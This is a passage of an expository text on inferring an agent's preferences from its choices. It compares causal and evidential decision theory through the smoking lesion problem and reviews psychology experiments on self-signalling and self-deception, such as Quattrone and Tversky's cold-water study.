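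How much an observer learns from a person's choice depends on what that person would have done if they had wanted something else. Suppose button b on Sally's vending machine breaks and gives a cookie or a bagel at random, while button a still gives a bagel nine times in ten. If Sally presses button b, the observer assigns probability 0.7 to her wanting a cookie, because she would probably have pressed button a if she had wanted a bagel. If both buttons gave a cookie nine times in ten, the observer would learn nothing from her choice about what she wanted.

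### What abstaining reveals

For a causal agent that likes smoking, smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5, as before. If it dislikes smoking, the values are −6 and −5. For an evidential agent they are −7 and −2 with the first taste, and −9 and −2 with the second. At alpha = 1, with even prior odds on the two tastes, the observer gets:

| Agent inside the observer query | Abstains if it likes smoking | Abstains if it dislikes smoking | Probability of liking, after abstaining |
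|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Evidential | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The evidential agent abstains whatever its taste, so its abstaining is almost no evidence of its taste, as with Sally's choice between two cookie buttons. Smoking would be stronger evidence, because an evidential agent that smokes probably likes it a good deal. It would raise the probability that the agent likes smoking to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a causal agent.

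More data can make the mistake worse. An evidential agent that likes smoking will abstain five times in a row with probability 0.97. After seeing this, an observer who wrongly assumed a causal agent would put the probability that it likes smoking at 0.007, while an observer with the right model would still put it at 0.49.

One remedy is to infer the kind of agent along with its preferences. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for people who discount the future inconsistently. They object that the usual methods treat every departure from optimal choice as random error, although someone may smoke every day and regret it. Their observer has a prior over whole agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, noise and type, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

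P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) · P(agent)

In Evans and colleagues' model, the agent's type determines whether it discounts and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. A modeller could also make the agent's decision theory part of its type. If the observer starts with even odds on causal and evidential agents, one abstention raises the probability of an evidential agent to 0.67 and lowers the probability of liking to 0.42. After five abstentions, the figures are 0.90 and 0.45. The observer rightly stays unsure about the agent's taste, because evidential reasoning could also explain the abstaining. Evans and colleagues want to use such inferences to recommend films and jobs, and eventually to help people with high-stakes decisions, where confusing fear of bad news with dislike could do harm.

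People seem to make inferences of this general kind. *Decision Making via Graphical Models* reports that when Jern and Kemp showed participants other people's choices between sets of objects, the participants' guesses about preferences closely matched those of a formal model of the chooser. It also describes related experiments by Jern, Lucas and Kemp on inferring what a chooser knows. In a game of this sort, a computer displays five letters and a player has to write a different one, but a cover may hide part of the screen. If the player writes a letter that is already displayed, the cover must have hidden it. Participants drew such conclusions much as the model did. However, causal and evidential agents would choose alike in both tasks, so the results don't show which kind of agent people assume others to be.

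### Evidence that people choose causally

An experimenter can test whether people choose as evidential or causal agents by keeping the correlation between action and outcome fixed and changing its explanation. The experimenter tells one group that smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8, and tells another that the same figures arise because a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An evidential agent would abstain in both groups, while a causal agent that likes smoking would abstain only in the first.

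Four experiments by Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, support the causal answer. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices much as they treated interventions. Hagmayer and Sloman expected these results from the theory in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006), which holds that deliberate decisions rest on simplified causal models and imagined interventions.

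*Decision Making via Graphical Models* draws on several other studies. People who believe that C causes E conclude that acting on E will make no difference to C. When their beliefs about the causal structure change, their decisions change too, in ways that observed associations can't explain. People who deliberate also make different and better choices than people who respond at once.

These findings fit the standard program well, but in many of the early tests the experimenters told participants what caused what, which is easier than working it out. The theory is also about deliberate decisions, and people do many things out of habit. In the abstract of a talk, *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*, Sloman (2016) claims only that people "sometimes" treat choice as an intervention.

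### Cheating on a medical test

The best-known evidence on the other side is an older study, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold circulating water. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the procedure in more detail. The students first kept the arm in until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told them that an inborn heart condition that shortens life affects how exercise changes tolerance of cold. They told some students that a bad heart increases tolerance after exercise, and told others the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put the arm back in.

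Most students' tolerance shifted in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Since the length of time someone stands the cold has no effect on their heart, the problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion:

heart → tolerance of cold

heart → length of life

Reversing the sign of the correlation for half the students was a good way to separate taste from reasoning, because disliking cold water can't explain why one group held out longer and the other gave up sooner. The same method would work for smoking. If we told a second group that the lesion makes people abstain, with the rates 0.8 and 0.2 swapped, a causal agent that likes smoking would smoke with probability 0.73 in either group. An evidential agent with the same preference would smoke with probability 0.007 in the first group and 0.999 in the second.

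But the students weren't straightforwardly following evidential decision theory. According to a release from the Stanford University News Service, most denied having tried to change their tolerance, and the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. Tversky called the denial "an essential step" towards believing oneself healthier. This makes sense even by evidential standards, because someone who knows they are enduring the cold in order to look healthy can explain their endurance without reference to their heart, which makes it weak evidence of health at best. The students needed a false belief about why they endured the cold as well as a wish for good news.

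Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that nothing in the results requires this second belief. A person may enrol in law school because she wants her parents' love and never believe, at any level, that this is her reason. Likewise, the students' wish for a healthy heart could have made them both shift their tolerance and believe that they hadn't. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifts the tolerance must register both the natural level and the faked one, so it does more than bias how the person reads the evidence. Mele's version is simpler to write as an agent program, since it needs only one belief about how the action came about, but neither version is the standard program.

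### Paying for good news

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have a formal model that combines the two ways of valuing an action. The value of an action is its ordinary utility plus a number λ times the pleasure or pain of what the action reveals about oneself. Applied to the lesion problem with the population's rates, an abstainer expects the lesion with probability 0.2 and a smoker with probability 0.8. If the dread of having it equals the 10 units that cancer costs, the advantage of smoking is

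1 − λ · 10 · (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 − 6λ

The advantage of smoking is 1 at λ = 0, the causal figure, and −5 at λ = 1, the evidential figure. A person's λ can also lie between these values, and anyone who likes smoking will lean towards abstaining if their λ is above 1/6.

The model also predicts that people who recognize their own motive get less comfort from abstaining but may still abstain. Suppose everybody abstains for the sake of good news and knows it. Abstaining then leaves the probability of a lesion at 0.5, so it brings no comfort. But a person who smoked might take the lapse as proof of the lesion. Smoking would then bring 5λ of dread and 1 unit of pleasure, so they still abstain if λ exceeds 0.2. Tversky and Quattrone made a similar point about Calvinists, who believed God had already chosen whom to save. Good works couldn't earn salvation, but a single sin could show that a person wasn't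 chosen.

Their experiment tested whether people will pay for this kind of comfort. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of the students could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. An answer was correct if it matched the majority of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned two cents. In a second round, the students saw the same characters in a new order. They guessed each character's gender before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. Each correct guess or classification earned two cents.

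A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the error or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding that it looked male couldn't make the guess correct, because the earlier group had already set the answers, and it would probably lose the student the two cents for the classification. A $40 bonus for the top three students went to the most accurate classifiers in one condition and to the best guessers in the other, which gave students in the second condition more reason to want their guesses to be right.

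| Bonus for | Label changed to match the guess | Label changed against the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classification | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

Some changes are just inconsistency, which the changes against the guess measure. Making a guess might also affect how a character looks, but it would do so in both conditions. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap either, because the two groups changed about the same share of labels, 30% and 32%, but differed in the direction of those changes. The students gave up small amounts of real money for signs of success that had no effect on whether they succeeded.

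### Whether the findings conflict

People may choose causally when it is clear to them that they are choosing, which would explain most of these results. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman propose in *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014) that people divide their belief between two causes of an action, free choice and factors outside conscious control. In one experiment, women changed their pain tolerance in the direction they believed predicted good skin, while their ratings of their own effort went the opposite way. The same pattern appeared in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly measured self-control.

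To add this idea to the lesion problem, suppose an agent gives probability w to the habit having produced its action, and 1 − w to a free choice equally likely to go either way. The lesion then has probability 0.5 + 0.3w if the agent smokes and 0.5 − 0.3w if it abstains, so the evidential advantage of smoking is 1 − 6w, the same formula as for λ. In this problem, choices alone can't show whether someone cares a lot about slight evidence or a little about strong evidence.

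Self-deceivers also change w to suit themselves. A person might attribute abstaining entirely to the habit and lower the probability of the lesion to 0.2, but call smoking a free choice and leave the probability at 0.5. No single query can return both numbers, because the revised probabilities, averaged over the two actions, must equal the initial 0.5. The evidential lesion program therefore isn't a model of self-deception either. To model self-deception, a program would have to let the agent's wishes influence how it explains its own action.

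If that account has to be flexible, precise feedback should make self-deception harder. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four dot-tracking experiments and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. The cold-water experiment fits this explanation too. Quattrone and Tversky pointed out that most people think they can't change their pain threshold at will, which makes it easier to deny having done so.

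In their other experiment, they gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide the margin in an election. Under one theory, students could imagine that their voting would induce like-minded people to vote, while under the other, their vote was no sign of the result. More students said they would vote under the first theory, although the causal effect of a single vote was the same in both. Denial of effort is a poor explanation here, because people know whether they chose to vote. The students may have reasoned evidentially, or they may have reasoned causally from a false belief that their vote would somehow influence others. The same two readings apply to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, who also know that they are choosing. The students in the voting experiment also only had to say what they would do, whereas those with their arms in the water had to put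 up with pain.

The standard program is a reasonable first model of a person making deliberate choices with a well-understood causal structure. It is riskier for behaviour that people may read as a symptom, such as smoking, drinking or putting up with pain. Observing people who already know whether they have the lesion would help a researcher who mainly wants to learn about taste. Both theories give the same choice probabilities for these people, so seeing one of them abstain lowers the probability that the person likes smoking to 0.27 under either theory.
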